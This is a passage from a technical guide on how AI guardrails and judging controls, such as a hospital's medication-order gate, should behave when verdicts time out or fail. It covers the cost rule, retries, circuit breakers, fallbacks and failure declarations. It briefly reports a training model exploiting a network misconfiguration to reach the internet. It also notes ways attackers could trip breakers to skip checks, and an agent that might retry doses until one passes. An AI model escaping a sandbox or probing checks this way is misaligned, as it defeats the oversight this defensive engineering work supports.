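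Stopping also does more harm the longer it lasts. A two-minute wait while the gate retries does almost none, but after six hours the delay may be as dangerous as many dosing errors. Suppose H stays at 1,000 times the harm of a short delay and B rises tenfold during a long outage. The threshold then rises from about 0.1% to about 1%, so with q at 0.2% the rule now favours opening the order gate. A hospital would do better to have a pharmacist check the orders, but if it hasn't arranged this, patients suffer the delay while the gate stays closed.

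The rule also depends on stopped work not being done some other way. In practice, a doctor may write the order by hand, or an employee may paste the confidential text into a public chatbot that has no controls. If the substitute is as dangerous as the unchecked work, failing closed interrupts the work without reducing the danger.

Users may also switch off a control that keeps stopping their work. *Countermind* (2025), a security design that itself fails closed by default, warns that overly aggressive detection settings frustrate legitimate users and make an application less useful. Repeated outages could plausibly have the same effect. A control with 99.5% coverage that fails open leaves 0.5% of the work unchecked. If it fails closed and staff respond by switching it off for 1% of the work, twice as much goes unchecked, and staff choose what to exempt. Published measurements of how often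 this happens seem to be lacking. Restricting the off switch to administrators helps, but they then face the pressure to use it. That pressure can be intense when a protective component stops a whole service, as happened to many websites in November 2025 because of a fault in Cloudflare's bot-detection system.

These arguments justify failing open for most quality checks, where an occasional bad release does limited harm and frequent interruptions would do more. They are weaker for a gate. A long delay for patients is a good reason to make the gate more reliable or arrange another way to approve orders, and the hospital can do either without submitting unchecked orders. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes a similar division for when the judging component exceeds its time limit. The system blocks high-risk actions and opens a priority audit case, while lower-risk actions may go ahead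 only with mandatory logging and escalation.

### Whether another layer will catch it

Engineers who want a control to fail open often say that another layer will catch whatever gets through. AI companies rely on this principle, called defence in depth, for much larger risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states, "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm," and adds that they can also limit the consequences or alert staff.

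Another layer sometimes catches the problem. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The second layer helped because the investigators could still intervene during the training run. A 15-minute delay might be too long for a medication order, since a nurse could already have given the drug.

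The cost rule can show how good the other layer has to be. If that layer catches a share c of the bad work that the missing control would have caught, the expected cost of release falls from qH to q(1 − c)H. For the order gate, with q at 0.2% and H at 1,000B, releasing and stopping have almost the same expected cost when c is 50%. When c is 90%, release costs 0.2B on average, compared with 0.998B for stopping. A good second layer can therefore justify failing open under the cost rule. But c applies to work that has just lost its first check, and it may be much lower than the layer's usual catch rate.

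The other layer may not check the same work. The hospital has three controls, but two read only discharge summaries, so neither would catch a dangerous medication order. Gemini CLI's later guards had a related weakness, because the policy enforcer had already turned its own failures into approvals.

The other layer may be down at the same time. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 high-severity incidents in Microsoft's systems for running AI models. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 40% of those were timeouts. About 96% of all the incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which programs reach a model. Two controls that share an endpoint would probably fail together, but if they used separate endpoints there would be a good chance, at least at this provider, that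 one would keep working during an incident.

Suppose the hospital's three controls were all due on every request and each reached a verdict 99.5% of the time. If their failures were independent, all three verdicts would be missing on about one request in eight million, or once every 80 days at 100,000 requests a day. If the controls shared one endpoint and always failed together, all three verdicts would be missing on 500 requests a day. Separate endpoints do not guarantee independence, because one slow component can hold up the program that calls the rest. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examined 150 production incidents, including ten timeout incidents. In eight of those ten, a single slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes.

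A layer that stays up can still make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a measurement by Kohli of nine leading judging models from seven families. The models' errors were so correlated that together they provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. A likely reason, given in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), is that models from different sources can share training data, design choices or evaluation methods. A pharmacist or a fixed limit on doses would be more independent of the order gate than another language model would.

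The argument that a control can fail open because another layer will catch what it misses is hardest to defend when several teams make it about one another's controls. If they all let their controls fail open for this reason, a shared outage removes every layer. Before relying on another layer, a team should name it, confirm that it receives the same work, and measure what it catches with the team's own control switched off.

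### What failing closed costs in availability

A request succeeds only if the assistant works and every control that fails closed reaches a verdict. Assume again that all three hospital controls are due on every request, that each has 99.5% coverage, and that the assistant itself is available 99.9% of the time. If the failures are independent, the shares multiply:

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.9841

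The assistant therefore serves 98.41% of requests and loses about 1,591 of 100,000, not counting those that the controls deny. It loses far fewer when fewer controls fail closed.

| Controls that fail closed | Requests served | Lost per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | 100 |
| Order gate | 99.40% | about 600 |
| Order gate and groundedness check | 98.90% | about 1,097 |
| All three | 98.41% | about 1,591 |

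Letting the two quality checks fail open saves about 990 requests a day, but about 500 requests a day then skip the groundedness check and about 500 skip the reading-level check. If medication orders were only a tenth of the traffic and only the order gate failed closed, about 150 requests a day would be lost in total, 100 of them because the assistant itself failed.

Assuming that the controls fail independently puts the number of lost requests close to its maximum, which is 1,600 if no two failures fall on the same request. If the three controls shared an endpoint and always failed together, failing closed on all three would lose only about 600 requests, because the failures would affect the same requests. Sharing an endpoint therefore reduces the number of requests lost by failing closed, but makes failing open more dangerous. A team that assumes independence for controls that share an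 endpoint will overstate both the protection from the other layers and the number of requests lost by failing closed.

An average also doesn't show how the failures are spread over time. At 100,000 requests a day, coverage of 99.5% could mean one missing verdict about every three minutes, or a single outage of nearly two days a year. Patients could tolerate the scattered failures much more easily, because a second attempt would usually succeed.

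The most direct way to lose fewer requests to a gate that fails closed is to make the gate fail less often. If the order gate is set to fail closed, raising its coverage to 99.9% would cut the number of lost requests from about 600 to about 200. A fail-closed control with no fallback that produced malformed replies as often as PolicyGuard's main classifier did would lose more than 10,000 of every 100,000 requests. Few teams could keep such a control switched on, even if they had good reasons for making it fail closed.

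### Sorting controls into gates and quality checks

Developers sometimes label a control by the subject it covers, so that anything about accuracy becomes a quality check. A better guide is what happens after the control releases the work. A team can ask four questions about each control:

1. *Could the worst thing it should catch do serious harm?* If not, the control is a quality check and the cost rule can decide. The reading-level check belongs here as long as a confused patient can easily ring the ward for an explanation.
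2. *Does "allow" give the system permission it would otherwise lack?* If the system may then submit an order, run a command or send something outside the organisation, and serious harm could follow, the control is a gate.
3. *Will a qualified person examine the work before it takes effect?* That person needs the time and the information to find the error. If nobody does this, a control against serious harm is a gate.
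4. *Would someone gain by getting bad work through?* If so, the ordinary rate of bad work is an unreliable guide to q, and a control against serious harm should fail closed.

The hospital's groundedness check shows how the answers can change. It guards against errors that could seriously injure someone. At first, a clinician reads every draft summary against the record, corrects it and decides whether to send it. The check helps the clinician review the summary but does not authorise sending it, so it is a quality check and can reasonably fail open.

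Suppose that 500 summaries a day go unchecked and that 0.2% of them, or one a day, contain a dangerous statement. If the clinicians catch 90% of these, one reaches a patient about every ten days. If H is 1,000B, the average loss is 0.2B from releasing an unchecked summary and 0.998B from withholding it.

The hospital then decides to save time by sending summaries directly to patients and their family doctors. One dangerous summary now goes out unchecked every day, and the average cost of releasing an unchecked summary rises to 2B. An "allow" from the groundedness check now also sends the summary without a clinician's review. The check has become a gate and should fail closed, although its code hasn't changed. The people who removed the review may not know that the check fails open, so the hospital needs to ask the four questions again whenever it changes what happens to the work after a control.

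## Responses between releasing everything and blocking everything

The hospital's groundedness check now determines whether a summary goes out, but the program doesn't have to block every summary that lacks a verdict. It can ask the judge again, try another judge, apply simpler rules, hold the summary until the judge recovers, or pass it to a clinician. It can also temporarily limit what the assistant does, or release the summary with a warning. Each response has drawbacks and suits only some kinds of missing verdict. The team must still choose between failing open and failing closed for cases that none of these responses resolves.

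### Asking the same judge again

A retry sends the same content to the same judge. It takes one more call and a few seconds, so most programs try it first.

Retrying a judge call that timed out helps much less when the cause of the timeout persists. An overloaded server is usually still overloaded a second later, and a long document takes just as long to judge the second time. Suppose that 1% of calls time out, which leaves 1,000 of 100,000 daily requests without a verdict. If retries fail independently of the first attempts, retrying once cuts that number to 10. If 80% of the timeouts persist, 800 requests fail again, along with two of the other 200 at the ordinary 1% rate, so about 0.8% of all requests still have no verdict. Further retries would hardly help, because the same 800 would fail each time.

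Retries therefore suit brief faults, such as a dropped connection, and many malformed replies, since a model that chooses its words partly at random may return valid JSON on the next attempt. They don't help with an expired key or a text that exceeds the judge's length limit. Sample code from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, retries only after the error codes it lists, such as those for "too many requests" or a gateway timeout.

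Error codes can be misleading, however. In June 2026, a fault in a component that supports rate limits caused OpenAI's servers to reject valid requests to its coding agent Codex for about 50 minutes, as if customers had sent too many (OpenAI, 2026). An incident in March disrupted the company's API for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). A retry within a few seconds would come before either kind of fault had ended.

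The program should retry only when the verdict is missing. If it also retries after a "deny", a dangerous order could be allowed by mistake on a later attempt. All attempts must fit within a deadline, which should be shorter than any time limit set by the servers in front of the control. With a three-second timeout and a one-second pause between attempts, two attempts take up to seven seconds.

Retries also add load when the judge can least handle it. If every call fails and the program makes three attempts, the judge receives three times its normal traffic. If a helper library makes three attempts for each of those, the judge receives nine times its normal traffic. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) calls this a retry storm. It recommends lengthening the pause after each failure and adding a random amount, so that programs that failed at the same time don't all retry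 at the same time. A control with a seven-second deadline has little room for longer pauses, so it also needs a limit on the total number of retries. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, recalls causing a small controversy on Twitter by claiming that retries mostly make things worse.

### Stopping calls with a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a service after too many recent failures. After a pause it allows a trial call, and if that succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Without a circuit breaker, the hospital's program would make about 4,167 calls (100,000 divided by 24) to an unavailable judge during a one-hour outage, and each would keep someone waiting for three seconds. With a trial call every 30 seconds, it would make about 120, and everyone else would get the next response at once.

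The term "open" is easy to misread here. As in electrical wiring, an open circuit breaker lets nothing through, so the judge receives no calls. Whether the work goes ahead is a separate decision. If the control fails open, then once the breaker opens, all work skips the check until a trial call succeeds, including work on which the judge might have reached a verdict.

An attacker may therefore want to trip the breaker. If very long texts make the judge time out, someone could send enough of them to open the breaker, and other users' work would go unchecked too. To prevent this, the breaker should count failures of the service, such as refused connections, and ignore failures that depend on the content. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) describes a variant, suggested by readers, that stops only the retries and still sends every first attempt. Each piece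 of work then gets one chance at a verdict, but users still wait for the timeouts.

### A second classifier or fixed rules

If the judge stays unavailable, the program can send the content to another model. This helps when one provider has an outage. It also helps with refusals, since Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one model will often judge what another refuses. It doesn't help with content that neither model can read, such as a corrupted transcript.

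The team has to write and test a second set of instructions, and a hospital has to share patient data with a second company. The backup classifier may also be less accurate, as the smaller model was in the PolicyGuard test. Under the cost rule, a weak backup can still be better than releasing the work unchecked, but the team needs to know its miss rate before an outage.

The backup also has to be separate from the main classifier. AWS runs independent copies of its infrastructure services in physically separated groups of data centres, and avoids deploying a change to several groups at once. The equivalent for two classifiers is to use different providers and access keys, and to change their instructions on different days.

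Fixed rules can run inside the program itself, so they remain available when every model provider is down, but they cover only the cases their writers foresaw. *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from Temporal, which makes software for running multi-step programs, combines rules with a model that classifies users' posts. In one example, the model rates a friendly product review as safe, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. In another, a post about a hiking trail matches no rule, so the model's "safe" rating is kept.

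The recipe doesn't cover a missing verdict. If the model were down, the rules could still block the product review, but the lack of a match would be weak evidence that the hiking post was acceptable. A team that wants rules to release work should write them as permissions. The hospital could let an order through if the drug is on a short list, the dose is within a fixed limit and the patient has no recorded allergy. It would hold all other orders. A pharmacist would have to maintain the list, and many safe orders would still wait. Rules that had to decide every case would have the same problem as KinyaMed's keyword matcher.

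### Holding work in a queue

A program can also store the work and submit it to the judge later. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* describes the same approach for databases, where an application keeps accepting customers' changes while the main database is down and writes them afterwards. A queue suits outages and throttling, because the judge can probably handle the content once it recovers. A text above the length limit will fail again, so the program should pass it to a person.

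The main drawback is delay, which can last much longer than the outage. If a control is due on every request, a one-hour outage leaves about 4,167 items in the queue. New work keeps arriving after the judge is working again, so only its spare capacity reduces the backlog. Clearing the queue takes four hours if the judge can handle 25% more than normal traffic, and ten hours if it can handle only 10% more, so the program should send urgent work first.

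Work can also go out of date while it waits. By the time the order gate approves an order, a doctor may have written the same order by hand, or the patient's condition may have changed. Each item needs an expiry time, and the program should confirm that an order still applies before submitting it.

### Human review

A qualified person can judge work that no model can, including content that the judging model refuses or cannot read in full. Human review works well for a few cases but quickly becomes impossible as the number grows. The table assumes that each item takes three minutes to review and, as in the earlier example, that medication orders make up a tenth of the traffic.

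| Work held for review | Items | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries without a verdict in a normal day | 500 | 25 hours |
| Orders without a verdict in a normal day | 50 | 2.5 hours |
| All requests during a one-hour outage | about 4,167 | about 208 hours |
| Orders during a one-hour outage | about 417 | about 21 hours |

Reviewing 500 summaries a day takes slightly more than three full-time reviewers. The one-hour outage creates 26 eight-hour shifts of work if every request needs a reviewer. Even if the hospital reviewed only the orders, it would need 21 pharmacists reading continuously to keep up during the outage. Few hospitals could find that many at short notice, so sending every missing verdict to a person would in practice mean holding the work.

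The quality of the review may also suffer. If 0.2% of the summaries are bad, reviewers will find at most about one bad summary in 25 hours of reading. Because the work is so repetitive, they will probably start to approve summaries without reading them closely, especially when a backlog is growing. Retries and a second classifier can help reviewers stay attentive by settling the easy cases first.

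### A reduced set of permissions

A program can also keep working while its gate is down if it stops taking the actions that need the gate. The hospital's assistant could still look up records and draft medication orders, which a doctor would then submit. This suits long outages of a capability gate. Someone has to list the permitted actions in advance, and the code that enforces the list must not depend on the gate.

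*AuthGuard-R* applies this idea to robots whose plans come from a language model. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the areas it may enter, numerical limits and an expiry time. A gate made of ordinary code checks each proposed action against the signed mission, and a separate gate checks physical safety. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks.

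When the authorisation gate hits an error or lacks information it needs, such as a current reading of the robot's state, the robot refuses ordinary mission actions. A separate policy pre-authorises a small emergency set, for example stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. Each emergency action is allowed only under narrow conditions, so that a gate failure doesn't become general permission to move.

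The researchers tested the gate's verdicts much more thoroughly than this failure policy. Their 16 unit tests passed, and the gate rejected 11 hand-made unauthorised actions while accepting seven legitimate ones. In 240 further trials, they planted false instructions in the input to two language models. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109. The researchers do not report any trial in which the gate crashed or timed out, or the robot used the emergency set. They also worked with symbolic actions, without a full simulator or a physical robot. Their results therefore support the gate's checks when it is running, but the failure policy is still untested, though reasonable.

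In an early run, the gate accepted an unjustified return to base because the mission's author had left out the condition that the battery must be low. Once the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. The proposed emergency set also includes returning to a safe position, so a similar omission there could let an attacker end missions with a false alarm. Even stopping can do harm if the robot is carrying a patient's medicine. A team should choose emergency actions that do little damage when someone triggers them without good reason.

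### Releasing work with a label

For many quality checks, the program can release the work with a visible label and retry the check later. A discharge summary might carry the line "No automatic check against the patient record has been completed". This suits timeouts and short outages when a person can still correct the work, but not actions that take effect at once, such as submitting a medication order.

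The label is useful only if the reader sees it and can act on it. A family doctor's computer system might import the summary's text and drop the label. A patient may not know how to check a summary against a hospital record. Readers may also stop noticing the label if it appears often, or assume that every unlabelled summary is correct. The later check requires another call to the judge and a way to reach everyone who received the summary. If no one were responsible for sending corrections, the hospital would learn about its mistakes but not correct them.

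### The argument against fallbacks

Several of these responses are fallbacks, in which a different mechanism takes over when the main one fails. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, AWS engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses them for critical failures. A fallback may not run for months or years, so its bugs stay hidden and its engineers forget how it works. It is also hard to test, because tests rarely reproduce the overload under which it will have to run. It usually works less well than the main mechanism too, since otherwise the company would use it all the time.

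Gabrielson's main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. Each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent answers about delivery times, because the database behind it could not handle the site's full traffic. If a cache failed, its server fell back to querying the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database. The database locked up, the whole site went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped work because they needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery times.

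A second classifier could fail in the same way. If it normally handles the 1% of requests on which the main judge times out, it receives about 42 requests an hour. When the main judge goes down, it receives 4,167 an hour, and its provider may reject most of them for exceeding the agreed rate. Human reviewers face a similar jump, but without a provider's automatic limit on how many requests reach them.

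### The outages of 3 September 2026

A backup from another company can fail while the main service is down. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic reported errors from 6:23 Pacific time and a fix at 9:16, and xAI reported a fix at 10:05. OpenAI's errors began at about 7:43. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes.

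The companies reported raised error rates during those 93 minutes, so many requests may still have succeeded. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a routing error at about 8:17 and later had another period of errors. Anthropic's and xAI's APIs, which a control might call, were also affected. OpenAI's notices named ChatGPT and Codex, so the effect on its API customers is less clear. Duke University's service notice *AI* (2026) warned that any application relying on OpenAI's models might be disrupted, then added that Claude was also having problems.

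The outages may have had a partly shared cause. xAI blamed a failure at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to unnamed "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic rents computing capacity from xAI but had attributed its own outage only to an infrastructure problem. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would resemble Amazon's 2001 outage. OpenAI blamed the routing error, and no company had confirmed a link when the press reports appeared.

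Even without a known cause, the overlap is a reason not to estimate joint downtime by multiplying failure rates. If two providers were each down 0.5% of the time and failed independently, they would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. Any two of these three companies had overlapping incidents for at least 93 minutes in one morning, about seven times as long. One day cannot establish how often providers fail together, and a second provider would still help in the many incidents that affect only one. But a team should find out whose data centres its backup runs in before relying on it.

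A control can also fail along with the product it guards. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 23 July a network fault at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, the API and image-moderation requests for some users. If a product and its control stop completely, no unchecked work goes out, but in a partial failure like this one, the product may still answer some users while the control is unreachable. The provider's automatic protection against hostile traffic then prolonged the outage by causing a second wave of disruption.

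### Keeping fallbacks in regular use

Engineers at DoorDash, a food-delivery company, defend fallbacks because they give a program another path that can work when its link to a service is down. Retries and healthy copies of that service cannot help then, they argue, because the program cannot reach any of them. The same reasoning supports using fixed rules inside the hospital's own program when its connection to every outside model has failed.

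Gabrielson allows an exception. If a system cannot do without a fallback, Amazon runs the fallback in production as often as possible. Ideally, both mechanisms run all the time, and the service sometimes uses the backup's answer even when the main one is available. He calls this failover, because the backup is then an ordinary part of the service. The hospital could send 5% of its requests to the second classifier every day, which would add 5,000 calls. This would reveal an expired key or a changed reply format before an outage did. It wouldn't show whether the classifier could handle the full load, which is 20 times higher, so the hospital would also have to agree that capacity with the provider and test it.

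The argument against fallbacks is weaker for responses that rely on parts already in daily use, such as fixed rules that run on every request or reviewers who regularly judge a sample of normal work. One of the alternatives Gabrielson recommends is returning an error and letting the caller handle it, and a gate that fails closed does much the same. He also recommends making the main mechanism more reliable. A team with little time would probably do better with one retry, a queue with an expiry time and a better main judge than with a second classifier that nobody has used since it was installed.

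## Writing down the failure behaviour

The hospital group must now record its decisions in a failure declaration, with one entry for each control. *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails*, a guide from the maker of the AISIX gateway, recommends that a rule specify the content, scope, action and owner, among other things, because nobody can deploy a rule like "Make AI traffic safe". The failure declaration needs more fields than these to cover missing verdicts.

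The declaration should be a file stored with the code, which the program reads at startup. Engineers then review changes to it as they would changes to the code. If the team keeps the declaration in a separate document, a programmer can change an error handler without updating the document, which will then no longer match the code.

### The fields of a declaration

| Field | What to write | Reason for it |
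|---|---|---|
| Property checked | The one question the control answers | Two properties under one switch have to fail in the same way |
| Kind | Gate or quality check, and the fact that makes it so | A change in that fact may require a different action |
| Routes covered | Every route on which the control runs, and any known gap | Colleagues won't rely on coverage that doesn't exist |
| Deadline | The total wait, including retries | Without it, another component's time limit may apply first |
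| Actions | One each for absent, timeout, error, nothing usable and partial | A retry may fix a timeout but not a text that is too long |
| Fallback | What the program tries before it stops or releases the work | People can prepare and test it |
| Longest time open | A limit, and what happens when it expires | A temporary bypass can otherwise last for months |
| What the caller sees | The message or error code | The caller needs to know whether to wait, retry or change the content |
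| Record | What the program logs for each missing verdict | Someone can count and review the cases later |
| Owner | A named role | Someone has to receive the alerts and answer for the choice |
| Override | Who may depart from the declaration, and for how long | People will press for exceptions during an outage |
| Blank fields | What the program does if an entry is missing | Otherwise a software supplier's default applies |

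*Property and routes.* Cloudflare's AI Gateway passes requests to model providers and can screen them. Customers choose an action for each of 14 hazard categories, separately for prompts and responses, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*. An entry reading "all responses" would be wrong, because the gateway doesn't evaluate responses from embedding models or from model types it doesn't recognise. It also doesn't check images that a response links to.

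A route can be missing for less obvious reasons. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across groups of servers, can ask an outside service called an admission webhook to approve changes to the system. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* (version 1.35), an administrator lists the changes to send to the webhook. If the matching setting is "Exact", a listed change made through a different version of the interface skips the webhook. The default setting, "Equivalent", sends those changes to the webhook too.

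*Deadline.* Kubernetes waits ten seconds for a webhook by default, and an administrator can set the limit to between one and 30 seconds. Envoy, a program that forwards web traffic and can ask an authorisation service about each request, waits only 200 milliseconds by default, according to a comment in Envoy's *External Authorization*. That may be plenty for looking up a user's permissions, but Cloudflare's classifier typically adds about 500 milliseconds to a request. If a team put a similar classifier behind Envoy and forgot to raise the deadline, most checks would probably time out, and if the team had chosen to fail open, those requests would go through unchecked.

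Products often group the kinds of missing verdict differently from how a team would. DefenseClaw, Cisco's security tool for AI agents, has three settings that use the words "fail open" and "fail closed". One applies when the tool can't use a reply, another applies when it can't reach a gateway, and the third overrides the reply setting for a single command-line session. Cisco wrote *Fail modes* to explain these settings because they share the same words.

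A fail-open setting can also let requests through when the check has returned a negative verdict. Forcepoint's web proxy has a fail-open setting with three options for the check that identifies users. The default lets requests proceed if the identity server doesn't respond or the client sends badly formatted messages. The most permissive option also lets them proceed after a wrong password, so an administrator who chooses it to keep the proxy working during outages also stops enforcing passwords.

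The service behind the control can help by reporting its own failures as errors. Under Envoy's *Authorization service (proto)*, an authorisation service can return "allow", "deny" or "error", and Envoy applies the operator's failure setting when it receives "error". If the service reports an internal crash as a denial, Envoy refuses the request even if the operator chose to fail open.

An absent control can't report that it is missing, so something else has to check for it. The program can compare the declaration with the controls that are running, both at startup and at regular intervals. *AISIX 1.0.0*, written by the gateway's maker, states that a rule the gateway cannot build at run time now appears on a status page, which the program could use in this comparison.

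The declaration should state the longest time a control may stay open. open-appsec, a firewall for web applications, waits up to three seconds for a verdict on a request or response and then lets it pass. After several timeouts in a row, it enters a "transparency mode", which its developers designed to protect the connection to the website. A team that wants similar behaviour should declare when the mode ends and who is notified. Otherwise a broken judge could leave the product unguarded, and users would notice only faster responses.

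By default, Envoy returns a 403 to the caller both when a request is denied and when the check itself fails. A person who gets that code can't tell whether to rewrite the request or wait. This matters more when the caller is an agent. If the hospital's assistant treats a gate failure as a rejection, it may try other doses until one gets through. If the response identifies the failure, the assistant can leave the order alone.

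Too much detail is also risky, since an attacker who learns that a check timed out on a long text knows what to send next. One solution is to give staff the cause and outside users a general message. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* describes a plugin that screens an agent's traffic with Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from Palo Alto Networks. When a scan fails, the plugin blocks the tool and gives the agent the reason, but the user receives only an apology that mentions a "security verification issue".

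A control that lets work through unchecked should also flag the missing verdict to any program that receives the work. Higress' *External Authentication* describes an option that makes the gateway mark, with a header, any request it lets through when the authorisation service fails. The receiving program can then refuse anything sensitive.

*Override.* A sample Kubernetes configuration includes an emergency exemption named "breakglass", which lets users with a special permission skip the webhook. This would let an engineer repair the system while the webhook is down, but for as long as the engineer has the permission, the webhook also skips their changes when it is healthy. An override limited to one piece of work, with an expiry time and a written reason, does less damage if everyone forgets about it.

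If an administrator leaves the failure setting blank, the result depends on which software fills it in. Kubernetes defaults to rejecting a change when the webhook that checks it fails. KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program Kubernetes runs, registers its own webhooks so that a failure lets the change through, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* for version 2.13. An administrator who knew only the Kubernetes default would wrongly expect a failed KEDA webhook to block the change.

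The safest rule is that the program refuses to start if a gate's declaration has a blank field. The same validation can catch contradictions. For example, the Prisma AIRS plugin lets an administrator leave the agent's model to decide whether to scan, but rejects this setting if the plugin is also set to fail closed. If the model skipped the scan during an outage, no scan would fail, so the fail-closed setting would never take effect.

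### Declarations for the three hospital controls

The hospital now sends discharge summaries without a clinician's review, so its groundedness check counts as a gate.

| Field | Order gate | Groundedness check | Reading-level check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property checked | The medication order is safe for this patient | The patient record supports every statement in the summary | A typical patient can read the summary |
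| Kind | Gate: "allow" submits the order | Gate: "allow" sends the summary | Quality check: a confused patient can ring the ward |
| Routes covered | Chat and the scheduled order job | Chat and the overnight batch of summaries | Chat; the overnight batch is a known gap |
| Deadline | 7 seconds for two attempts | 20 seconds for two attempts | 3 seconds for one attempt |
| If absent | Block every order, alert the owner | Hold every summary, alert the owner | Release, alert the owner |
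| After a timeout | Retry once, then fallback | Retry once, then fallback | Release |
| After an error | Retry a dropped connection once; otherwise fallback | Fallback | Release |
| If nothing is usable | Retry once, then fallback | Ask a second classifier, then a clinician | Release |
| If the verdict is partial | Keep a "deny"; otherwise fallback | Send to a clinician | Apply the verdict to the whole summary |
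| Fallback | A pharmacist reviews the order; once ten are waiting, doctors submit orders themselves | A queue, urgent summaries first; after four hours a clinician reads the urgent ones | None |
| Longest time open | Never opens | Never opens | Seven days, then the medical director decides |
| What the caller sees | "The safety check did not run. We have not submitted this order." | Ward staff see "Waiting for a check against the record" | The summary, with the ward's telephone number as usual |
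| Record | Order number, cause, action, time, version of the declaration | The same for each summary | The same for each summary |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist | Medical director | Head of patient information |
| Override | Duty pharmacist, for one order after reading it | Senior doctor on the ward, for one summary after reading it | The owner, who may hold summaries for up to a day |
| Blank field | Block | Hold | Release |

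The order gate's fallback needs two stages because a pharmacist can read the 50 or so orders that get no verdict on a normal day, but not the seven or so a minute that get none during an outage. At that rate, the program reaches the limit of ten within two minutes, and from then on the assistant only drafts orders.

The groundedness check can use a queue, since most summaries can wait an hour. If urgent summaries go first, they should reach the four-hour limit only in an outage that lasts nearly that long. Clinicians couldn't read the whole backlog at that point, so they read the urgent summaries and the rest keep waiting.

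When the judge has read only part of a text, the right action on its partial verdict depends on what is being checked. The unread end of a long order may contain the dangerous drug, and one unsupported sentence anywhere in a summary can mislead a doctor. Reading difficulty tends to be similar throughout a text, so a verdict on the first few pages is a reasonable estimate for the whole, though the record should still show that the verdict is partial.

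The reading-level check has a seven-day time limit so that someone senior has to decide whether to repair, replace or remove the check. Stopping the summaries would still be the wrong response at that point.

In the program, the declaration replaces the mixture of return values in the original order gate. The gate now returns "allow" or "deny" only if the judge reached that verdict on the whole order, or a "deny" on the part it read. In every other case it returns the name of the problem, such as "timeout". The program that calls it then looks like this:

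```
result = order_gate(order)

if result == "allow":
    submit(order)
elif result == "deny":
    withhold(order)
else:
    act(order, declared.get(result, "block"))
```

The last line looks up the declared action and blocks the order if it finds none. If the gate returned an unforeseen value, such as "unsure", the program would block the order, whereas the original code would have submitted it. A route that calls `submit` directly bypasses this check, so `submit` itself has to require proof of an "allow", or of a pharmacist's approval, before it sends anything.

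### How existing products declare it

In most products, the declaration is only one or two settings. Mend's *Error handling* describes a library whose main setting, `raise_guardrail_errors`, has the same name as the one in OpenAI's Guardrails library. The table compares both libraries with the other systems discussed above.

| System | Setting | If nobody sets it | What one setting covers |
|---|---|---|---|
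| Cloudflare AI Gateway | None of its own; follows the action chosen for each category | "Block" stops the request, "flag" lets it proceed | One category, but a single "block" category stops the whole request |
| AISIX | `fail_open`, `output_fail_open` | Stops | One guardrail, on requests or on responses, with exceptions |
| OpenAI Guardrails | `raise_guardrail_errors` | Proceeds | Every check that the client runs |
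| Mend | `raise_guardrail_errors` | Proceeds | Every check that the client runs |
| Prisma AIRS plugin by cdot65 | `fail_closed` | Stops | The whole plugin, except four components that ignore it |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | `hook_fail_mode`, `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` | Proceeds | Unusable replies and an unreachable gateway, respectively |
| Kubernetes webhooks | `failurePolicy` | Stops | One webhook, for errors and timeouts alike |
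| Envoy | `failure_mode_allow` | Stops | One authorisation filter |

Kubernetes and Envoy, which are general infrastructure systems, fail closed by default, while products built for AI vary in whether they fail open or closed. A team that moves a control from one system to another can therefore reverse the control's failure behaviour without changing its own policy.

Cloudflare's approach means customers don't have to choose the failure behaviour separately. The result is usually sensible, because a category important enough to block is often important enough to fail closed. But customers can't set a category to block real violations and fail open. The hospital would need that option if it wanted its reading-level check to withhold unreadable summaries but release unchecked ones.

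The rule also doesn't cover every way a response can bypass blocking. If a customer requests a streamed answer through Cloudflare's REST API, the gateway evaluates the answer and logs the result, but the user receives the whole answer even if it falls in a category set to "block". On its other endpoints, the gateway evaluates the answer before delivering it in one piece.

OpenAI's and Mend's libraries use the same setting name and default but report failed checks differently. In OpenAI's library, a failed check looks like a pass. Mend's result also shows that the check did not enforce anything, but it adds a field, `execution_failed`, that is true only after a failure. Developers can use that field to tell a failure from a pass and write a separate failure action for each control, which the single setting doesn't offer.

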